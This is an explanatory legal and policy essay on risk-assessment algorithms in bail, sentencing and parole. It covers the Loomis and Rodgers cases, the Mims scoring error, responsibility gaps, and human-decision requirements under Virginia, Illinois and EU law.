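The presentence report included an assessment from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that uses a person's criminal file and an interview. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), it displays three bars, each on a scale from one to ten, for pretrial risk, the risk of any reoffending and the risk of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The maker, Northpointe, treats how the tool weighs its inputs as a trade secret.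 The method may not be very elaborate. One of the justices cited research in which a model using only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS.

The score came without a recommendation, so this was a score-informed decision. The report warned that risk scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor urged Horne to use them. Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision) and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a maximum of 17 and a half years.

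### Three arguments about due process

Loomis claimed that the use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. He argued first that a defendant has a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that he could check the information that went into it. The COMPAS report listed 21 questions with his answers, including 12 earlier arrests, and he could dispute any of them or argue that the scores were wrong.

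A defendant also needs to know how correcting an answer would change the score. A lawyer with Kentucky's form could correct an answer and add up the points again. But if Loomis had shown that he had 10 arrests rather than 12, neither he nor Horne could have worked out whether his score should fall. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief about the tool, but the court refused, over her dissent.

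Second, Loomis argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, whereas the score described a group. The court agreed that the score described a group. The state corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures under supervision could score medium or high for violence without ever committing a violent offence. But the court thought a judge who weighed the score with other facts would still be sentencing an individual.

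His third argument was that COMPAS took account of sex. The two sides disagreed about how it did so, and the state said that the tool only compared each person with others of the same sex. The court accepted that this made predictions more accurate and found no proof that Horne had relied on Loomis's sex. Loomis had not argued that the tool denied him equal protection of the law, so the court did not decide whether it did.

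### What a judge may do with COMPAS

All the justices who took part upheld the sentence, but they limited how judges may use the score. A judge may use it to help divert low-risk people from prison, assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, or set the conditions of that supervision. A judge must not use it to decide whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or treat it as the deciding factor on community supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

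Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must now warn the judge that

- Northpointe has kept the weights and the scoring method secret;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk people, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares people with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment; and
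- its makers designed it for corrections decisions such as treatment and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update these warnings as new research appeared. A judge who reads the warnings learns to be careful, but not how much less weight to give a score of nine.

The limits are also hard to apply together. The score could help a judge decide whether Loomis could live safely in the community, but it could not determine whether he should go to prison. For Loomis these were nearly the same question, because ruling out probation meant prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify this in a separate opinion. She wrote that a judge may "consider" COMPAS, meaning weigh it among other factors, but may not "rely" on it, or depend on it. equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, announced in a notice titled *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that Wisconsin could go on using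 the tool, and quoted the court's condition that judges observe its limitations and cautions.

### How to prove that a score was decisive

Whether a judge relied on a score or only considered it depends on what the judge was thinking, and the defendant has to prove reliance. Under Wisconsin law, Loomis needed clear and convincing evidence that Horne had relied on an improper factor. At a later hearing, Horne said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The justices accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight, although at sentencing he had named it as one of his reasons for refusing probation.

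When Horne said he would have imposed the same sentence without the COMPAS score, he was in effect testing who decides, by keeping the official and removing the score. But this was a thought experiment, and he did it after Loomis had challenged the sentence. He may well have been right. Loomis's own lawyer conceded that he would not have contested the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. Still, a judge can be sincerely mistaken about what influenced him, and no one else can check whether he is.

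Requiring independent reasons doesn't solve this, because the reasons may not be independent of the score. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, so a judge who cites a long record and then a high score that "reinforced" it, as Horne put it, may be counting the same arrests twice. A judge swayed by the score could also write an adequate explanation without mentioning it.

Statistics would rarely help a particular defendant either. In Dane County, when the PSA recommended cash bail, commissioners required it from 43% of defendants without the printout and 52% with it. If the printout only ever moved commissioners towards its recommendation, it accounted for about nine of every 52 cash orders made with it, or one in six. A defendant in that group who blamed the printout for his own cash bail would probably be wrong. On the same assumption, this sort of evidence could show that a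 score probably changed a given case only if the score more than doubled the rate of a harsh outcome, and "clear and convincing" is a higher standard than "probably".

Better evidence of whether a score changed a sentence would have to come from the sentencing itself. A court could require judges to write down a provisional sentence before they open the risk assessment, and to explain any change afterwards. Some judges would stick to their first figure out of pride, but a defendant would at least have a document to cite. Abrahamson wanted a less demanding rule, that judges state on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. That would give an appeal court more to review, but it would not show what the judge would have done without the score.

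### Why June Rodgers sued a foundation

New Jersey largely replaced money bail on January 1, 2017. Judges there must consider the PSA and a recommendation based on it, but make the final decision themselves. On April 5, state police arrested Jules Black, who had a felony conviction, for possessing a gun. A judge released him the next day without requiring money because, according to Rodgers's complaint, he had a low PSA score. On April 9, Black allegedly shot and killed her son Christian, who was 26.

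Rodgers sued the governor, another state official, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, and Anne Milgram, whom she called the PSA's chief architect. CBS News reported that Duane Chapman, the bounty hunter and television personality, was supporting the family. His trade depends on money bail, so the suit was also part of a fight over bail reform.

Rodgers sued the foundation under product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. She argued that the PSA was defective because it ignored gun possession and sex crimes. A driver injured when a badly designed tyre bursts can sue the manufacturer without ever having dealt with it, and Rodgers wanted the same rule to apply to a formula.

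In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected the comparison for two reasons. Both rest on a legal reference work that New Jersey courts often follow, which defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, or something similar enough. First, the foundation did not distribute the PSA commercially, which Rodgers didn't contest on appeal. Second, the PSA is a formula, which is neither tangible nor similar to something tangible. The judges regarded it as information and guidance, and thought that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious free-speech problems.

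The opinion is non-precedential, so it doesn't bind later panels. Northpointe couldn't use the first reason because it sells COMPAS, but the second would still protect it. The second reason is debatable because the PSA, unlike a book that gives a judge ideas about bail, takes facts about a named person and produces a number for use in that person's hearing.

### The judge's discretion as a legal obstacle

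The trial court had given another reason for dismissing the case, which the appeal court did not need to consider. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Product Liability for Risk Assessment Tool* (2019) quotes Judge Joseph Rodriguez's ruling that Rodgers had not plausibly alleged proximate cause, a link between the defect and the death close enough for the law to recognize. He wrote that New Jersey judges have "complete discretion" to reject the recommendation, and that this creates an obstacle "in every case".

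Rodriguez's reasoning is defensible as a rule about legal liability, since the law often stops tracing harm back once someone has made a free and informed choice. But the score may still have made a difference. Kentucky's judges were also free to ignore a recommendation in 2011, and it still changed some of their decisions. The reasoning works only where an official has discretion. If a rule had required Black's release because of his score, as Alaska's did for some defendants in 2018, the foundation couldn't have pointed to a judge's choice.

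Rodgers would also have faced a factual problem. The complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, said that her son would be alive if Black had been in custody. That is true if Black was the killer, but she would also have had to show that a better tool would have kept him in custody. The prosecutors' policy may have mattered more than the tool. The ABA Journal's *Bail industry battles reforms that threaten its livelihood* reports that after the killing, the state attorney general's office issued guidelines under which prosecutors would normally seek detention in gun-possession cases. The guidelines changed how the state treated people like Black without altering the PSA's formula.

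### Immunity and what remains

Rodgers could not have got damages from the judge who released Black. Judges in the United States have absolute immunity from damages claims over their judicial acts, even when they act wrongly or maliciously. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court applied this immunity to an Indiana judge who had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilized, without holding a hearing or notifying the girl. The exception is for a judge who clearly has no jurisdiction at all, and a bail judge has jurisdiction over bail.

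The usual defence of immunity is that judges who feared being sued would decide cases to protect themselves. At bail, they would probably detain more people, because a murder victim's family would have a much larger claim than someone jailed needlessly for a week. In Albright's model, the threat of such lawsuits would raise the penalty a judge faces for a release that goes wrong.

Parole officials can have similar protection. In *Martinez v. California* (1980), a parolee had killed a 15-year-old girl five months after his release. The Supreme Court upheld a state law that made the parole officials immune. It also held that the state had not deprived her of life under the Constitution, because her death was too remote from the parole decision.

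A person a judge has jailed or sentenced can still appeal or, like Loomis, ask for a new sentencing hearing. This can change the order but doesn't compensate the person for time already spent in jail. A victim's family can sue the attacker, who seldom has money, or apply to a state compensation fund, which pays limited sums whether or not an official made a mistake. The family might also sue a contractor whose staff had been careless with the data, but they would have to show that the contractor owed them a duty and also answer Rodriguez's point about the judge's discretion.

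Otherwise, the remedy is political. Governor Chris Christie publicly defended New Jersey's law but conceded, in New Jersey 101.5's *Christie on ‘Dog the Bounty Hunter’ bail reform lawsuit*, that some people would commit crimes while on pretrial release. He was honest about the policy but did not address Black's case. Rodgers took her argument to Congress a year after losing her appeal, telling a House subcommittee that she was "a victim of bail reform" (Gross-Rodgers, 2021, *From Miranda to Gideon*).

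### The missing points in San Francisco

Rodgers complained about the PSA's design, but in a San Francisco case from the same year, staff had entered the wrong facts into the tool. Police arrested Lamonte Mims, 19, for gun possession on July 4, 2017, while he was on probation for breaking into cars. Judge Sharon Reardon released him on July 11 under a programme of regular check-ins. Five days later, Mims and Fantasy Decuir robbed Edward French, a 71-year-old photographer, at the Twin Peaks viewpoint, and Decuir shot French dead. Both are serving life without parole for the murder, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life*.

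A non-profit, the Pretrial Diversion Project, calculated PSA scores for the city. Its head, Nancy Rubin, said that staff had miscounted the days Mims had already spent in jail (NPR's report, carried by WGBH as *Did a bail reform algorithm contribute to this San Francisco man's murder* (2017)). KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates* describes the error as the omission of a jail stay in San Mateo County, worth two points. Mims's score of six put him in the orange zone, for release with conditions. Two more points would have put him in the red zone, for no release.

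Neither lawyer then corrected the error, though both could have caught it. According to the transcript quoted by KTVU, the prosecutor said that the PSA appeared to take account of everything in his file, and asked only that Mims report four times a week if released. The judge also had the criminal record. The prosecutor was best placed to object, because Mims's own lawyer had no reason to point out a mistake that helped his client.

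The judge could have released Mims even with the right score, so nobody can be sure that the two points led to French's death. But the link is stronger than in Rodgers's case, because there was a definite error, it moved the score across a cut-off, and the prosecutor said in court that he had used the result.

French's partner blamed the judge, and a former police chief asked who had made the mistake. Rubin promised to retrain her staff on reading jail sentences in criminal records. KTVU also reported that a felon's PSA score rises for using a gun but not for carrying one, and Rodgers had made a similar complaint. The designers chose that rule, and it had nothing to do with how the staff calculated scores.

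### Did the judges take the blame for a system?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, describes cases in which people blame the nearest human operator for an accident in an automated system that the operator barely controlled. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

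Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in one crucial tank, and operators who thought there was too much water shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had neglected known faults and engineers had designed a misleading control room.

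Like the operators at Three Mile Island, Reardon was working with a false reading. But the operators lacked a gauge, while she had the criminal record as well as the score and could refuse release. Having only a few minutes to decide and seeing a scientific-looking number may reduce a judge's practical control, but she still has far more than the people in Elish's examples. It was at least partly fair to blame Reardon for the release. The score may even have made her decision easier to defend, as recommendations did for Kentucky's judges.

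The concept fits Alaska's 2018 rule better, since judges there had no choice about some of the releases they ordered.

Rodgers's case had a different result. The law assigned the decision to the judge, and the trial court treated the judge's discretion as a reason not to hold the foundation liable. But immunity meant that the judge wasn't liable either. This differs from the problem Elish worries about, in which a person takes too much of the blame.

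### Is anyone missing from the chain?

Matthias made the stronger claim in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do. His argument starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. A programmer who writes fixed rules controls what the machine does, and an operator who follows the manual takes over that control. But some machines change their own rules while in use. He imagines a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and no operator chose it. He argues that if we can't do without such machines, we will face harms for which our usual ways of assigning responsibility leave no one to blame.

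The PSA doesn't create this gap. It is a fixed list of nine factors, and the error in Mims's score was easy to find once someone looked. Matthias himself holds that the programmer of a fixed, checkable procedure remains responsible for how it behaves.

COMPAS looks closer to his examples because Loomis couldn't see how it worked, but Northpointe could. The company kept its method from him for commercial reasons, and a legislature or court could require disclosure as a condition of using the tool. Pennsylvania's random forest would be a harder case, since its builders can't easily explain a particular forecast. But it doesn't change itself between hearings, and the board members who read its forecasts still vote on parole.

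One part of Matthias's argument does help with Rodgers's case. He notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society usually shares the cost through taxes or insurance. A defendant with a correctly calculated low score may still kill someone. If everyone handled Black's case properly, his release was a risk that New Jersey had knowingly accepted for thousands of defendants, and the fair response would be to compensate the families of people killed rather than search for a defective product.

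### Answering for separate steps

Several people are responsible, each for a different step, and this is the best reply to the idea of a responsibility gap. The table shows what each group chose and who can demand an explanation or a change.

| Who | What they chose | Who can call them to account |
|---|---|---|
| Tool designers | Which facts count, and for how much | Agencies and courts that can stop using the tool |
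| Legislators and local policymakers | Whether to use the tool, the cut-offs and the recommendations | Voters, and courts if the policy is unlawful |
| Staff who calculate the score | Which entries in the record to count | Their employer and the agency that relies on them |
| Prosecutors | Whether to seek detention or check the score | Their superiors and voters |
| Judges | The order itself | Appeal courts and, in many states, voters |

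On this view, French's partner and the former police chief could both have been right. The judge should explain why she released a man with that record, and the non-profit should explain the missing points, and neither is excused by the other's explanation. The designers' decision to leave out gun possession needs a separate defence, based on evidence about whether including it improves predictions.

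The weakness of this reply is that being answerable for a step doesn't guarantee an answer. Northpointe wouldn't disclose its weights, San Francisco's court declined to discuss Mims's release or the PSA, and nobody could test Horne's account of his own reasoning. Dividing responsibility into steps also lets each person shift it to the next. More lawsuits for damages may not fix this, since they could push judges towards needless detention. Keeping a record of who entered each fact, who set the cut-off and what the judge intended before seeing the score would be a simpler improvement. With that record, Loomis could have tested Horne's claim, and a prosecutor reading Mims's file might have noticed the missing jail term before the hearing ended.

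## Virginia and the European Union: laws that require a human decision

The court in Loomis's case let judges consider a risk score as long as they had other reasons for the sentence. Some legislatures have set their own conditions for what counts as a human decision. Virginia requires only that a person be involved. Illinois forbids judges to deny pretrial release based on a score alone. European Union law restricts solely automated decisions, and the EU's highest court has held that a credit score can be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

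### Virginia's House Bill 1642

Ryan McDougle, the Republican leader in Virginia's Senate, told the public radio station WMRA (2025) that he feared decisions like those in the film *Minority Report*, based on predictions rather than on what a person had done. No law on AI could remove prediction from bail, because judges also make predictions when they don't use software.

The bill became law with almost no opposition. The Virginia Public Access Project's *HB1642* (2025) reports that the governor returned it with amendments on March 24, 2025, and that on April 2 the House accepted them 96 to 0 and the Senate 40 to 0. The law took effect on July 1. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the judge or other official charged with a decision on pretrial release, sentencing, probation or parole to make that decision, and it prohibits making one "without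 the involvement of a human decision-maker". Defendants may challenge the use of a recommendation or prediction in any way the law already permits.

The law covers any "machine-based system or algorithm" that analyzes data and generates recommendations or predictions. Virginia's pretrial agencies use a points checklist, so it matters whether "machine-based" describes both nouns. If it does, the law covers the checklist when a spreadsheet adds the points but not when an officer adds them by hand. If it describes only "system", the law covers the checklist in both cases, because a fixed procedure for adding points is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. The second reading is more sensible, since the defendant's position is the same however the points are added. In practice, staff usually enter the answers into a computer, so the law would cover most checklists on either reading.

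### From "solely" to "involvement"

A judge who follows the score every time would have had more trouble under the earlier drafts of Virginia's House Bill 1642 than under the final act. *House Bill No. 1642* (Virginia General Assembly, 2025) is the bill as introduced, and *Virginia House Bill HB1642* (Virginia General Assembly, 2025) shows the version both chambers passed in February alongside the final act.

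| Version | Main requirement | May a judge follow the score every time? |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, January | A qualified person approves each output before use and records why they accepted, changed or rejected it | Yes, with a written reason each time |
| House committee, January | The score is not the sole basis, and a human makes the final decision | Only if the judge has some other basis too |
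| Passed by both chambers, February | The official in charge decides, and not solely on the basis of the score | Only if the judge has some other basis too |
| Enacted, April | The official in charge decides, and a human decision-maker is involved | Apparently yes |

The governor's amendment thus removed the only limit on how far an official may rely on a score. The change was easy to miss because the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, which summarizes amendments for legislators, described the new wording on human decision-makers as "clarifying language" and did not mention that it replaced the ban on relying solely on a score. In March, WMRA had correctly reported that the version then on the governor's desk would prevent decisions based solely on AI. According to The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025), the national association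 of court reporters had approached the governor's office about the bill and celebrated the result as a model for other states.

A judge who has accepted every recommendation for a year has still been involved in every case. A defence lawyer could argue that a judge who signs whatever the software produces has not "made" the decision. The lawyer would then have to prove what the judge was thinking, which Loomis failed to do, and a record of accepting every recommendation would not be enough.

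Virginia's law rules out software that jails or frees people without an official taking part. Even Kentucky's automatic release involves a specialist, who checks the charge and the score but has no choice about the result. Virginia could probably adopt the same scheme by making the specialist the official in charge of the decision. Its legislators could also copy Louisiana's parole rule, since they can override one statute with another.

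### Illinois and the sole-basis rule

Illinois, which ended money bail in September 2023, kept the kind of limit that Virginia dropped. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Denial of pretrial release*, a judge may not use a risk assessment tool as the sole basis for denying release. The statute names such tools directly, so it clearly covers a paper checklist. All pretrial decisions must be individualized, but the sole-basis rule applies only to decisions to detain.

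That rule may be the least important protection in the statute. Before a judge can detain someone as dangerous, prosecutors must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant very probably committed an offence on the statute's list, that he poses a real and present threat on the specific facts of the case, and that no conditions of release could reduce the threat enough. A score has no bearing on guilt and can't show what electronic monitoring would achieve. The defendant can appeal, and the judge must explain in writing why milder conditions would not work and must find at every later hearing that detention is still necessary.

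The Coalition to End Money Bond (2026) says that judges in Cook County, which includes Chicago, get guidance from the PSA. The Illinois General Assembly's *Determining the amount of bail and conditions of release* entitles the defence lawyer to see the information and scoring system behind a tool's result, and to dispute the tool's validity, if a court uses the tool to help set conditions of release. Loomis had unsuccessfully asked for roughly the same rights.

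An Illinois judge could still detain every defendant whom the tool rates high-risk and prosecutors want held, provided she wrote adequate reasons each time. But an appeal court can compare those reasons with the evidence, and if the evidence is too weak, the court overturns the order, whatever part the score played. The Bail Project, a charity that pays bail for poor defendants, welcomed the end of money bail but called the law a missed opportunity to take a stand against the tools.

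### How a credit score became a decision

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ. SCHUFA, a private credit agency, had supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general account of its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It said that its clients, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

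Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether calculating a credit score was already such a decision, even though a bank then used the score to decide whether to grant a loan.

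The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. They read the word "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a probability. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and it affected OQ significantly because, on the German court's findings, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges asked whether the score was automated, not whether the bank's refusal was, so putting a bank employee between the score and the refusal doesn't take the score outside Article 22.

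The judges wanted to close a gap in OQ's ability to get an explanation. If the bank alone had made a decision, she could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it didn't know how the score worked. Under the ruling, this kind of scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A law that authorizes it must provide safeguards, including the rights to have a person intervene and to challenge the outcome.

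It is less clear how strongly a lender must draw on the score, because the phrase "draws strongly" came from the German court's question and the Court of Justice set no threshold. The finding about banks is also close to an agreement rate. Banks turned away nearly every applicant with a low score, but they might have rejected many of them after reading their files, and the judges did not ask how many. On any reading, the ruling would be a poor fit for the commissioners in Dane County, since they often departed from the PSA's recommendations.

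### Police, courts and prisons have a separate law

The ruling concerned credit and the GDPR, and it does not directly decide anything about bail or parole. When public authorities handle personal data to investigate or prosecute crimes or to carry out sentences, they fall largely under the Law Enforcement Directive. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion on some key issues of the Law Enforcement Directive* (2017) sets out the directive's scope. A directive requires EU countries to pass their own laws, so the details vary by country.

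Article 11 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016) requires member states to prohibit a decision based solely on automated processing if it has an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affects them. The only exception is for decisions that EU or national law authorizes with appropriate safeguards, including at least a right to obtain human intervention. Consent is not an exception, which makes sense because people in custody are hardly free to refuse. The article also forbids profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health.

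The key words, "based solely on automated processing", are the same in both laws. A Catalan prisoner's lawyer could therefore argue that a "high" level from RisCanvi is itself the decision if the parole judge draws strongly on it. The gap that troubled the Court of Justice exists there too, because the judge usually gets the level without an explanation. But the prison department could reply, with good reason, that RisCanvi's levels are not solely automated, because prison staff rate the items and can change the level. The lawyer's argument would be stronger against a score that software produced directly from court records.

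Guidelines on the GDPR from European data protection authorities, revised in 2018, treat a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies a computer-generated profile without any actual influence on the result. The person reviewing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines aren't binding, and they concern the GDPR rather than the EU law on criminal justice data. By their reasoning, though, a judge who only signs hasn't made the decision, a point that Virginia's statute leaves open.

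### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024, available with its later amendments on EUR-Lex, regulates the tools and the organizations that use them. It bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. The chapter containing the ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

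Most reoffending scores use criminal records and other information, and they probably belong to the Act's "high-risk" group, whose systems are lawful under conditions. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending when the assessment does not rest solely on profiling. The Act's definition of those authorities includes bodies that carry out criminal sentences, so it should cover a prison service. A separate entry covers systems that help judges research or interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts. That entry doesn't mention risk scores, so a score that a court's own staff produce for a bail judge could fall under either entry, or arguably neither.

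Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These conditions are more demanding than Virginia's, but they apply to the maker and the organization. The Act does not require a judge to write down why she accepted or rejected a particular score.

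None of these oversight duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the start date for Annex III systems, including those used in law enforcement, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, so the duties may apply to an old tool later than to a new one.

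It is also uncertain whether a points checklist is an "AI system" under the Act. The definition requires a machine-based system that infers how to produce its output, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A form whose weights a committee chose seems to fall outside the definition. Kentucky's old form and RisCanvi are harder to classify, because a regression derived their weights from data but the finished tools only add them up. A court could therefore face stricter duties if it uses a random forest than if it uses a checklist that makes the same mistakes.

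### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, doubts that rules like these protect people. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that all of them rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people do badly.

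Some of that evidence comes from outside the courts. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight, with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. Volunteers with no aid did better on the monitoring task.

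In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked people online to predict whether defendants would fail if released, and showed some of them a risk assessment. Participants who saw the assessment still predicted less accurately than the assessment alone. They could not judge its accuracy or their own. Seeing it also tended to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

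Volunteers with nothing at stake may behave differently from judges, and the court studies suggest that they do. Judges in Kentucky, Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city rejected many recommendations, so they don't usually defer blindly to the tool. But oversight requires officials to depart from the tool in the right cases, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have done that no better than chance. Green's doubt therefore still holds in a narrower form, because a law that lets judges override a score doesn't make them good at deciding when to do so.

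He also argues that oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can buy a poor tool and, instead of defending the purchase, point to the official who makes the final decision. The vendor also escapes responsibility. This kind of reasoning helped the foundation behind the PSA in the trial court in Rodgers's case.

Green would put the main burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The justification would then need public review and democratic approval. ICE's unannounced removal of the "release" recommendation would have failed immediately. Louisiana's rule is a harder case because elected legislators passed it openly. Only the demand for evidence could have stopped it, and the legislators might have approved that part without scrutiny too.

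### What an official needs in order to oversee a score

Green's proposal would improve the tools that reach a court, but even a good tool leaves out relevant facts. Alaska's did not count convictions from other states, and Louisiana's does not count what a warden has seen a prisoner do over ten years. Only a person with the power to depart from the score can act on such facts, and a defendant can speak to that person. These are strong reasons for human oversight, provided that the official can exercise it in practice.

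Laws leave out time for review more often than any other condition. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that human overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). He was discussing Gmail accounts, but Kentucky's judges were also short of time, deciding bail in phone calls of a few minutes. Checking a twelve-item form against a criminal record could easily take longer than one of those calls.

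The official also needs to know what went into the score and how far the case is from the cut-offs. Judges in Kentucky were told only the risk level. Illinois gives the defence the scoring system, which may be more useful than giving it to the judge, because a defence lawyer has a reason to look for mistakes that harm the client.

Officials need to be able to depart from a risk tool's recommendation in practice as well as formally. ICE officers had the formal authority, but their supervisors could reverse any release, and an official who expects to be reversed will soon stop departing from the recommendation.

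Recorded reasons help a later court, but if judges must explain only their departures from the score, following it becomes easier and the requirement itself increases deference. Virginia's original bill avoided this by requiring a reason for accepting the score too. That would have taken officials time in every case, and some would have copied the same sentence into each file. A provisional decision, written before the official opens the score, would be better evidence of the official's own judgment.

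### One hearing under five sets of rules

Suppose police have charged a 34-year-old man with burgling an occupied flat. Software finds two old thefts and a missed court date in his court records, rates him high risk and recommends detention. Prosecutors ask the judge to hold him. His lawyer says he has a steady job, can stay with his sister and would accept electronic monitoring. After four minutes, the judge orders detention and gives the tool's high-risk rating as her only reason. She has followed the tool's last 200 recommendations to detain.

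The table compares that hearing with one in which she also writes that he threatened the tenant during the burglary and explains why monitoring would not protect the tenant.

| Rule | The score is her only reason | She adds facts and explains why monitoring won't do |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's AI law | Probably complies | Complies |
| Virginia's bill as the chambers first passed it | Breaks the rule | Probably complies |
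| Illinois | Unlawful | Lawful if the evidence is clear and convincing |
| Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive | Arguably automated, so needs a law with safeguards | Probably a human decision |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Depends on the tool's design and the judge's training, authority and support | The same |

The first column shows only that Virginia's AI statute adds little to the arguments the man's lawyer can make. The judge must still follow the state's ordinary bail law, and the order could still be unlawful under it. In an EU country, the lawyer could cite the 200 cases and argue, by analogy with SCHUFA, that the score was the decision. The government would answer that the man appeared before a judge who had full power to release him, which is the human intervention Article 11 requires. The guidelines on routine approval would support his lawyer's argument, but they don't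 bind the court.

In the second version, the judge may have found her reasons only after reading the score, and might have released him if it had been low. An Illinois appeal court could still examine whether he made the threat and whether monitoring would have kept him away from the tenant.
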